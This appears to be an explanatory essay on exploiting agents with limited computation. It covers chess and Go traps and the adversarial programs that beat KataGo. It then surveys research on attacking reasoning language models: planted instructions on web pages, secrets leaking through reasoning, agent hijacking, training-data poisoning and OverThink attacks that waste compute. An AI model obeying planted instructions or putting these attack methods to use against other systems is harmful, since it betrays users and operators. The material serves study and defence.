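In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board, so an opponent can exploit an agent only by finding lines of play that the agent hasn't worked out. A bank, by contrast, can profit from hidden facts about its mortgages.

A traditional chess program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the last positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and the other player the one with the lowest. Programmers call this minimax, and *Control Strategies for Two Player Games* (Abramson, 1986) treats it as the standard model of computer games. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work. The program therefore stops at some depth and estimates who is ahead there, mainly by counting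 pieces.

Ignoring everything past that depth leads to errors known as the horizon effect. Suppose an agent searches four moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, and finds that it will lose a bishop, worth about three pawns, on the fourth. If it first gives up a pawn that the other player must capture, it will lose the bishop on the sixth move instead, beyond the search depth. The search then counts only the lost pawn, so the agent gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well.

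### A trap one move too deep

A trap is a tempting move whose refutation lies just beyond the agent's search depth. Suppose the game is level and the agent looks three moves ahead. The opponent leaves a pawn where the agent's queen can take it. If the agent develops a knight instead, it gains a positional advantage worth about half a pawn, because the opponent has wasted a turn.

If the queen takes the pawn, the opponent can move a rook to cut off the queen's retreat. The queen can capture that rook, but another piece protects it, so the opponent captures the queen. With a queen worth nine pawns and a rook worth five, the agent's scores are as follows.

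| Line of play | Score after three moves | Score after four moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent develops the knight | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Queen takes pawn, opponent makes a routine reply | +1 | +1 |
| Queen takes pawn, rook cuts it off, queen takes rook | +6 | −3 |
| Queen takes pawn, rook cuts it off, agent does something else | +1 | −8 |

An agent that searches to a depth of three takes the pawn. It scores the capture at +1 because it expects the routine reply, since cutting off its queen would appear to lose the opponent a rook. At a depth of four, it would see that the capture leads to −3 and develop the knight instead. Once the rook has moved, a search of three moves reveals the danger, but by then the agent can do no better than trade its queen for the rook.

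Most chess programs keep following captures past their normal depth until the position is quiet, so they would find this trap. To fool them, an opponent would need a trap that ends with a quieter move.

The opponent must choose the bait before the agent replies, so it has to look five moves ahead when the agent looks three, and examine 35², or 1,225, times as many final positions. If both programs skip every line of play that can't affect the result, the ratio falls to about 35 at best. A chess opponent usually has to find its traps by searching, whereas the opponent with the scrambled string started from the answer and could add difficulty with almost no extra computation. However, the chess opponent can reuse a trap in the opening against every agent that reaches the same position.

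An ordinary minimax program wouldn't set this trap, because it assumes that the agent will find the best reply and so counts only the half pawn it would lose. The trappy minimax algorithm also considers the chance of a mistake. Game programs often search one move deep, then two, then three, until they run out of time, so they have a score for each reply at every depth. A reply that looks good for the agent at shallow depths but bad at the greatest depth is a likely mistake. Trappy minimax will choose a slightly inferior move if it allows such a reply and the potential gain is large.

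In the example, the opponent gains three pawns if the trap works and loses half a pawn if it doesn't. If the trap works with probability p, its expected gain is

3p − 0.5(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. An opponent who knows how deeply the agent searches doesn't need to estimate p, because the trap will either certainly work or certainly fail. People are less predictable, but an Othello program called Desdemona still earned a higher rating against human players on Yahoo! Games with trappy minimax than with the standard version. Since a rating covers whole games, it doesn't show how often the traps worked or what the failed ones cost.

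### The price of a failed trap in poker

Poker players set traps by pretending to be weak. Suppose the opponent knows in the last round of betting that it has the winning hand. If it bets $10, the agent will call 40% of the time, so the bet earns $4 on average. If it checks (bets nothing), the agent may bluff with a $10 bet, which the opponent will call and win. Checking pays better only if the agent bets more than 40% of the time. Against an agent that never bets, each attempt costs the opponent the $4 it would have made on average by betting.

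The opponent can lose more than that by building a whole strategy around a habit the agent may not have. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round, and the opponent believes the agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If that belief is right, always playing paper earns the opponent an average of 25 cents a round. But if the agent switches to scissors, the opponent loses $1 every round.

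Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a compromise called the restricted Nash response. Imagine that the agent must follow the opponent's model of it with probability w and can otherwise play whatever hurts the opponent most. The opponent picks the strategy t that maximises

w·u(t, m) + (1 − w)·min u(t, s),

where u is the opponent's expected payoff, m is the model, and the minimum runs over every strategy s open to the agent. When w is 0, the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy and ignores the model. When w is 1, it plays the best response to the model and ignores the risk. For rock-paper-scissors, the solutions are as follows.

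| Weight on the model (w) | Opponent's strategy | Profit if the model is right | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | each move a third of the time | $0 | $0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 16.7 cents | 33.3 cents |
| Above 8/9 | always paper | 25 cents | $1 |

The strategy in the middle row gets two-thirds of the maximum profit with a third of the maximum risk. Playing paper in a third of the rounds and choosing at random in the rest has the same worst loss, 33.3 cents, but earns only 8.3 cents when the model is right. In general, no strategy with the same worst loss as a restricted Nash response can earn more against the model. If one did, it would score higher in the formula, and the opponent would have picked it.

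An earlier method capped the worst loss at a fixed amount, but it was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. The restricted Nash response works in poker because it is an equilibrium of a modified game, and poker researchers already had ways to compute equilibria. The talk *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007) covers the restricted Nash response under "Playing to Win, Carefully", after sections on playing to not lose and playing to win.

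The opponent's confidence in its model can also vary from one decision to the next, since it will have watched the agent act thousands of times in some situations and hardly ever in others. A later method therefore sets the weight for each situation according to how much evidence the opponent has there. Another method searches only to a limited depth but has to keep every earlier part of the game in its calculations, which works for poker but is impractical for games that last many moves.

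### Training a program to beat KataGo

Go is a long game in which players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Nobody can compute a best response to a strong Go program, but an opponent can train a second program to look for its weaknesses, as Timbers and colleagues proposed.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses these estimates to decide which lines of play to explore. Visits measure how much KataGo searches, and are roughly the number of positions it adds to its search for each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't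 search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

The opponent's program learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo.

1. It started from a random network. Starting from KataGo's own network might have produced a slightly better Go player instead of one that looked for weaknesses.
2. When it looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The opponent therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but didn't need to see the numbers inside it.
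3. It trained only on its own moves, because it was learning to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.
4. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

The opposing program first exploited a weakness in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, territory containing enemy stones doesn't count, even if those stones have no hope of survival. The opposing program left hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass without removing them, then passed too and won. After training that used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

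This trick stopped working when KataGo searched just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues also blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while a move could still affect the result. The patched version never lost to the trick again, but it had a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so both players should pass. The patched KataGo had to move, and another program learned to set up such standoffs.

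Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a much stronger attack. The attacking program places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring. The program then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attack also works against KataGo without the patch, as the table shows.

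| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. In any case, 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few people could practically defend KataGo this way.

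Training the ring attack took about 2,220 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a V100 graphics processor running for a day). This is about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and probably less, because Wang and colleagues used a cautiously low estimate of KataGo's total. They could have stopped earlier. The program won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits after using 4.7% of KataGo's computation, and 94% after using 7.6%.

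### Weak players with a strong trick

The program that beats KataGo is bad at Go. One of Wang's co-authors, a novice, beat it playing either colour. The program then played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level. Ordinary amateurs beat it, even though KataGo beats every human. If the program had beaten KataGo by being better at Go, it would have beaten the amateurs too.

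The trick also works to some extent on programs that the attacking program never trained against. Without any changes, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacking program was also at a disadvantage because it kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

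People do much better with the trick because they can adapt it. Another of Wang's co-authors, a strong player, learned it from records of the program's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot on the same server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several top Go programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

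The opponent therefore needs only one training run to develop the trick, and others can copy it without any further training. The bot on the server kept losing because it played by the same fixed rules in every game and did not record its losses.

### Three ways to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by having 0.08% of KataGo's training games start from hand-picked positions with a ring, so that it would learn to judge them. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 400 games against the newest version at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their program for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring. Against the old KataGo, the program's win rate fell from 97% to 56% after the retraining.

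In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence as it stood a year later, along with two others. The last column of the table below compares the computation that went into each attack with the computation that went into the version of KataGo it beat. The figure for each attack includes the computation for any earlier attack program it started from.

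| Defence | New attack | Visits | Opponent's win rate | Share of agent's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
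| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different kind of network | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions makes the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

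Wu added positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the program that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023 and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, after which it won 75% of games against the May version of KataGo. KataGo's own training between December and May had taken about 8,000 GPU-days, though most of that went into ordinary improvement.

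Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against the latest attack, then trained the attack against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous attack more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. But the attack program usually found another kind of ring, and after the ninth round it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

This defence did make attacks harder to find. Two programs that Tseng and colleagues trained separately against the final version won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The researchers can't say whether further training would have made these attacks much stronger, because the original attack had also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before its win rate suddenly rose.

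Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while learning to resist them took 282. Defending the agent this way therefore needs far more computation to find its weaknesses than to fix them. The agent may also become weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the version trained through all nine rounds.

The third defence replaced the network. KataGo's standard network is convolutional, so it combines information from neighbouring points step by step until it covers the whole board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and then fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but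 at 65,536 visits it still lost 78% of games to a retrained attack.

The 467% in the table overstates how much compute that attack needed, because Tseng and colleagues trained their program for only 563 GPU-days and most of the attack's compute had already gone into the original ring attack. Retraining took about 410 GPU-days. Even without retraining, the original attack won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network that combines both designs, which handled ring positions better than a convolutional one but still misjudged some.

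All these results are for versions of KataGo released by May 2024. That month, its developers also began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack.

### Too little search or bad judgement?

Searching one move deeper is enough to avoid the chess trap, and 32 visits are enough to avoid the passing trick. If the ring attack were the same kind of trap, KataGo could avoid it with a reasonable amount of extra search.

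Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, found the last position in each from which it could still have won, and gave it more search there. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. These games were against an early version of the ring attack, which had been trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits.

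The fully trained attack hides the danger for longer. In a sample of 25 games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits, its last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where it had searched less. As in the chess example, the opponent had set a deeper trap in response to the deeper search.

Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and had it search each position with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. KataGo routinely reads much further than eight or so moves ahead, so depth alone can't explain these mistakes.

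A better explanation is that KataGo's search relies on its network to decide where to look. In simplified form, it next explores the move with the highest value of

Q + P√N/(1 + n),

where Q is the estimated chance of winning with that move, P is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of visits to the position so far, and n is the number that went to this move. Suppose the network gives 90% to one reply and 0.1% to the one that begins the capture, which also looks five percentage points worse. The search first tries the unlikely reply after about 4,000 visits. If the capture depends on a second move that looks just as unlikely, the search needs about 4,000 visits to the position after the first one, which takes roughly 40 billion visits in total.

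These numbers are illustrative, and KataGo's actual rule has more parts, but they show how a search of a billion positions can miss a short sequence if the network assigns very low probabilities to two of the moves in it. A longer search would eventually correct the mistake, but it would need too much computation to be practical.

Wang and colleagues also found direct evidence of a fault in the network. They built pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The change did not affect the best move or which groups of stones would survive, yet many versions of KataGo gave the two positions very different chances of winning. Inside the network, a few groups of artificial neurons responded quite differently to complete and broken rings, and training on ring positions changed the same groups.

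The vision transformer's defeats suggest that the fault isn't specific to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. Both sides then share a blind spot, so neither tries to build a ring around the other's stones and neither learns to escape one. They suggest training against a varied group of players instead, or letting the agent keep learning while an opponent tries to exploit it.

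More search still helps. Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly KataGo's results improved with search against the attacks and against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest ring attacks than to beat the copy, although the copy was a far better Go player. Extra search worked well against the gift attack and some of the weaker ring attacks.

An amateur can stop the ring attack with almost no search, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent finishes surrounding the ring. Tseng and colleagues estimate that amateurs can almost always find the right defence to all the attacks in their study. The problem that defeats KataGo therefore takes a huge amount of computation only for an agent whose search starts from the wrong judgement, whereas inverting a scrambled string is hard for any agent.

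## Language models that can spend more time thinking

KataGo's operator can make it search longer by allowing more visits per move. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can similarly let them reason longer about questions in ordinary language. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. Longer reasoning therefore takes more inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer one request.

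Users of commercial models can often pick an effort level such as low, medium or high. With open models, researchers can control the length of the reasoning directly. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) set limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the reasoning reaches the limit, their program ends it and asks for the final answer. If the model stops reasoning early, the program adds the word "Wait" to prompt it to continue.

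The agent or its operator then chooses the computation budget for each request, as in the think-or-guess game. But an opponent who writes part of its input, such as a web page, can also affect how long the agent reasons.

### OpenAI's tests of o1

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI published *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, a study of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied only how much reasoning they requested, without training the models against the attacks, and recorded how much computation the models used.

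The simplest tests used mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a passage that the opponent controlled and the agent was told to ignore. The opponent won if the agent answered 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. In other tests, the agent had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions, follow a clear rule, refuse harmful requests, or identify altered images.

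The measure of the opponent's effort depended on the attack. It was the length of the text the opponent supplied, the number of planted instructions, the number of steps in an automatic search, or the number of attempts (up to 25) by another language model that learned from its failures.

In the mathematics tests, the opponent won more often when it put in more effort. For any fixed effort, though, its success rate fell towards zero as the agent reasoned for longer. On web pages with planted instructions, the rate reached zero in most settings. The study measures the two sides' efforts in different units, so it doesn't show which side needs more effort to stay ahead. The agent also has to reason for longer on honest requests, unless it can tell which requests are attacks.

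Sometimes more reasoning helped the opponent at first. When the opponent wanted the agent to give the right answer times seven, the attack failed if the agent did very little reasoning, probably because the agent couldn't do the extra multiplication. With somewhat more reasoning it could, and the opponent's success rate rose before falling.

More reasoning didn't reliably help the agent refuse harmful requests. One attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests but up to 25% of the time on reworded ones, and extra reasoning didn't appear to reduce the higher rate. At every level of reasoning, the language model that could try repeatedly also succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity in the rules. Some answers that counted as failures gave general information that the agent's policy arguably allowed.

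They list four things an agent needs to resist attacks: it must be able to separate instructions from other text, there must be rules about what is allowed, it must know those rules, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last, so longer reasoning can't be expected to fix an unclear rule.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five effort levels it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

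| Effort level | Success rate of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level roughly doubled the work of finding a successful prompt. The middle column covers only 80 prompts per level, too few to distinguish the top three levels. Reusing prompts also saved the opponent a lot of work. At level 5, new attempts succeeded about 4% of the time, compared with 19% for prompts that had worked at another level.

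### Too little thinking and wasted thinking

If longer reasoning protects the agent, an opponent can try to shorten it. Zaremba and colleagues found an input that shortened the agent's reasoning and made another attack more successful. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. An operator can watch for this because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect. Most of the study's other attacks did not noticeably shorten the agent's reasoning.

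Unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign. Zaremba and colleagues compared the 5% of cases with the most reasoning to the typical case at each requested effort level. The opponent succeeded more often in the long cases at every level except the lowest. In those cases, the agent seemed to have got stuck in unproductive loops. The loops may not have caused the failures, because a confusing input could cause both. Still, an operator can't assume an answer is safe just because the agent thought about it for a long time.

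The automated attacker sometimes found inputs that made the agent use up its effort on irrelevant work. Models also waste reasoning when no one is attacking them. *Inducing Overthink*, a 2026 paper on such attacks, cites research in which reasoning models repeated the same reasoning when a question lacked a necessary fact, instead of declining to answer. In other research it cites, software agents kept predicting the results of actions they could have tried.

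### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have repeated OpenAI's 2025 experiments in full on current models. *Climbing the Hill* reports the closest 2026 test, in which the agent, a later OpenAI model called GPT-5.6-Terra, carries out simulated tasks involving code repositories, daily life and shopping. The attacker is another language model, which is trained against GPT-5.6-Terra and then left unchanged while the agent's effort level varies.

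| Agent's effort | Opponent succeeds in one try | Opponent succeeds within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning lowered the attacks' success rate, but it stayed well above zero. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier results, because the tasks and attacks were different. It does show that a higher effort setting may give little protection against an opponent trained to attack the agent. Suppose a successful attack costs the agent $10 and one request in 100 contains an attack. Moving from low to high effort then saves an average of 0.18 cents per request, so if protection is the only benefit, the extra reasoning is worth buying only if it costs less than that.

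Repeated attempts mattered more than effort. If every task were equally vulnerable and each try independent, a 17.6% chance per try would give the opponent an 86% chance of succeeding within ten tries. The actual figure is about half that, which suggests that some tasks are much easier to attack than others.

Turning on reasoning made another model easier to exploit. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), one attack on Qwen-Flash succeeded in 33% of simulated banking tasks with reasoning off and 66% with it on. Success rates also rose in nearly all the other combinations of attack and task. The paper suggests that reasoning helped the agent carry out the opponent's complicated instructions without helping it recognise them. This resembles the initial rise in OpenAI's times-seven test, but the experiment had only two settings, so it can't show whether even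 more reasoning would have lowered the success rates.

Reasoning may also fail to correct a fault that the opponent put into the agent's training data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens reduced the success of one such attack by 12%, but the faulty reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens and above. Another attack, which made the agent insert advertisements, succeeded about 80% of the time regardless of the limit.

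### When the opponent can read the reasoning

OpenAI's study counted only the agent's final answers, and many companies hide their models' reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), judging first the final answers and then the reasoning.

The results for final answers were similar to OpenAI's. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the model QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from keeping a secret in about 60% of attacks to keeping it in about 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused around 70% of them throughout.

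The trend reversed when the reasoning was judged. R1-Qwen-14B kept its reasoning free of the opponent's instructions about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time at 16,000 tokens. The model's score for keeping secrets fell by roughly 60%, and models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it somewhere is at least

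1 − (1 − p)^L.

If the chance p of revealing the secret at each token is one in 10,000, the chance of revealing it at least once is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In practice p may change, since a model may become less likely to reveal a secret once it has reasoned that it shouldn't. But more reasoning in the same chain can't undo an earlier disclosure.

How much this matters depends on what the opponent wants. If the agent's reasoning repeats a planted instruction and then rejects it, this counts as a failure on the test even though the opponent gains nothing. But an opponent who wants a password can read it in the reasoning if it appears there, even if the final answer is perfect.

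Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem if the agent can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write commands to outside tools in their reasoning. One model, Phi-4-reason, avoided unsafe commands every time with a limit of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time with a limit of 8,000. The models couldn't actually use the tools, so the result is preliminary. Opponents can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants did so at least ten times for both o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

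### Thinking helps most when training has prepared the agent

OpenAI found that extra reasoning helped only a little against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the images misled a version of o1 46% of the time at first and 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. They propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble material from the agent's training. An agent that can't make sense of an altered image can't apply its instructions to it, however long it reasons. KataGo's search had a similar weakness because it relied on a network that misjudged rings.

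To test this, they compared three related models with different amounts of training on altered images. The opponent changed an image in small steps until the agent gave the answer the opponent wanted. The prompt told the agent to trust a written description over the image. They gave the agent more to process by repeating that description. The table shows the average number of steps the opponent needed when it could make large changes.

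| Earlier training on altered images | No description | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained far more than the others, but two-thirds of its gain came from the first copy, which gave the agent useful information as well as more text to process. The remaining gain of about 12 steps is uncertain because each average has a standard error of 8 to 10 steps. When the opponent could make only smaller changes, the lightly trained model also benefited, from 18.8 steps with no description to 27.2 with five copies. The heavily trained model withstood all 100 of the opponent's steps.

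McDonald and colleagues also had these models reason in words about 200 altered images. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the model without special training, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the heavily trained one. Only the last two gains met the paper's strict test of statistical significance, but the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is just six images. A larger model that could reason for thousands of tokens provides stronger evidence that reasoning helps more after such training. It gained significantly from reasoning only after the researchers had trained the part that processes images to resist alterations.

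Other large models gained little. Llama-3.2-Vision, which has 90 billion parameters but had no special training, improved only from 27.0% to 27.5% on the altered images, so size alone did not make up for the lack of suitable training.

### The cost of attack and defence as models grow

If longer reasoning works best in an agent with the right training, the computation needed to defend the agent includes the computation used for that training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the computation used to train models that sort text into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. The models had between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters. The researchers repeatedly attacked each model and trained it on the successful attacks and other examples. They then calculated how much computation an opponent needed to succeed 2% of the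 time.

Opponents had the advantage at every size tested. When the defender doubled its training computation, the opponent could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the computation it used for each attack. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the line relating the two amounts has a slope below 1. With a slope of one half, for example, if the defender uses four times as much computation for training, the opponent needs only twice as much for each attack.

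As the models grew, attackers needed more computation to overcome the same amount of defensive training. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it. No model in the study had reached that point.

A small amount of defensive training still helped a lot. Before this training, an attack on a single email succeeded half the time using a millionth of the computation it took to build the model. Defensive training used a hundred-thousandth of what building the model took and cut the success rate below 10%. That was as much computation as ten attacks, but it protected the model on every later email, while the opponent had to work on each email separately.

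Without defensive training, larger models weren't reliably safer. For film reviews, an attack that almost always fooled the smallest model succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. But for spam, one model was easier to fool than another with one-fiftieth as many parameters. Training against one kind of attack protected models less, or hardly at all, when the attacker's text appeared in a different part of the input.

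Howe and colleagues' main attack searches for its text using the agent's internal calculations, which takes a lot of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger models strongly deter computation-heavy attacks of this kind but offer minimal protection against ready-made attacks that need little computation. An opponent can also reduce the computation needed by developing an attack on a substitute model and transferring it to a larger one. The advantage Howe and colleagues expect large models to have may therefore not hold against an opponent who can choose whichever working method needs the least computation.

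### Correct answers that cost too much

An opponent can harm an agent by making it waste computation, even if it still answers correctly. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the opponent adds material to a source that the agent will consult. The agent then does a great deal of irrelevant reasoning but still gives the right answer. The user may never notice the extra computation because many companies hide the reasoning.

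The increase depended on the task.

| Task | Reported increase in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Questions with changing answers (FreshQA) | 13 times |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 46 times |
| Problems that need several steps (MuSR) | 12 times |
| Tasks with images | up to 2.7 times |
| Coding agents | up to 17 times |

The paper's summary gives a maximum of 17 times for coding agents, but its introduction gives 12.7 times. All these figures describe attacks that the researchers designed to waste computation, so they don't measure how often agents encounter such material in ordinary use.

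Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models. If an ordinary answer took 1,000 reasoning tokens, they would cost 27 cents. Using 13 times as many tokens would cost $3.51, and 46 times as many would cost $12.42. Material that multiplied the cost by 46 would double the average cost if it affected one request in 45.

If users have free accounts or fixed subscriptions, the company that runs the application pays this bill. Slow answers can also delay other users' requests. If the reasoning reaches the limit on response length, someone may pay and get an incomplete answer or none.

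In the bet on the scrambled string, the opponent collected the money the agent lost. Here it profits only indirectly, for example by making a competitor's service slow or expensive. But one altered page can affect every agent that reads it, so the construction cost per use can be very low.

A revised version of OverThink partly updates its results for newer models. It reports that newer generations use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens and that prices per token have risen sharply. It gives a 180-fold price increase from GPT-3.5, which cost $1.50 per million output tokens in 2023, to GPT-5.5 Pro. This exaggerates the typical increase because it compares a basic model with one near the top of the price range.

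An operator can cap the loss by limiting the agent's reasoning. With a limit of 10,000 tokens in the example above, no answer could cost more than $2.70 in reasoning. But the agent would also have to guess at legitimate questions that need more thought than the limit allows. Kumar and colleagues tested several existing defences and found that they mostly either failed to stop the slowdown or made the agent worse at its task.

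## Software agents that bargain and buy

An agent with a fixed computation budget has to decide what to think about and for how long. When it bargains, that decision also affects the deal. Larson and Sandholm (2000) analyze this in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, using the example of two delivery companies that could save fuel by sharing vehicles. Each company has its own routes to plan, and sharing creates a larger joint planning problem. All of these problems are NP-complete, so the companies use programs that always have a plan ready and keep improving it as they run.

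Both companies compute until a deadline without seeing each other's work. One of them then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for sharing. In the simplest version, both know in advance who will make the offer, when the deadline is, and how good each plan will be after any amount of computing.

1. The agent accepts any offer worth at least as much as its own plan. It therefore spends all its time improving that plan, which helps it whether or not there is a deal.
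2. If the opponent wants a deal, it offers exactly what the agent's plan is worth and keeps the rest of the joint plan's value.
3. The opponent spends all its time on the joint plan if J − A > B, where J is the value the joint plan will reach, A is the value of the agent's plan and B is the value of the opponent's own plan. Otherwise, it works only on its own plan. If it split its time, it would end up using a worse version of one or the other.

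The values below are invented to show how the deal changes with the time available.

| Hours of computing | Each company's own plan | Joint plan | Agent gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $70 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | $45 | $100 | $45 | $55 |
| 4 | $48 | $110 | $48 | $62 |

After one hour, the joint plan is too poor to be worth sharing. With more time, the companies make a deal, and the opponent gets all the gain from it. The agent never uses the plan it worked on, and the plan's only effect is to raise the offer.

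If a faster computer let the agent find a $52 plan in two hours, the opponent would have to offer $52 and keep $48. If the opponent could instead complicate the agent's routes without affecting the joint plan, so that the agent found only a $35 plan, the opponent would keep $65, gaining a dollar for each dollar the agent failed to find.

The problem gets much harder when nobody knows how quickly the plans will improve. The opponent may then switch between problems as results come in, and may work on the agent's problem to estimate what the agent will accept. Larson and Sandholm give a method for planning these choices. With two possible results per step on each problem and only four steps, their bound on its running time is proportional to 8^16, or about 280 trillion, so an agent that used it might have no time left to plan its routes.

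### Too many options

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which some language models buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the food, and any other order is worth nothing. If the dish costs $10 on average, a customer who pays $10 gains $10 from a correct order and loses $10 if the restaurant has no live music.

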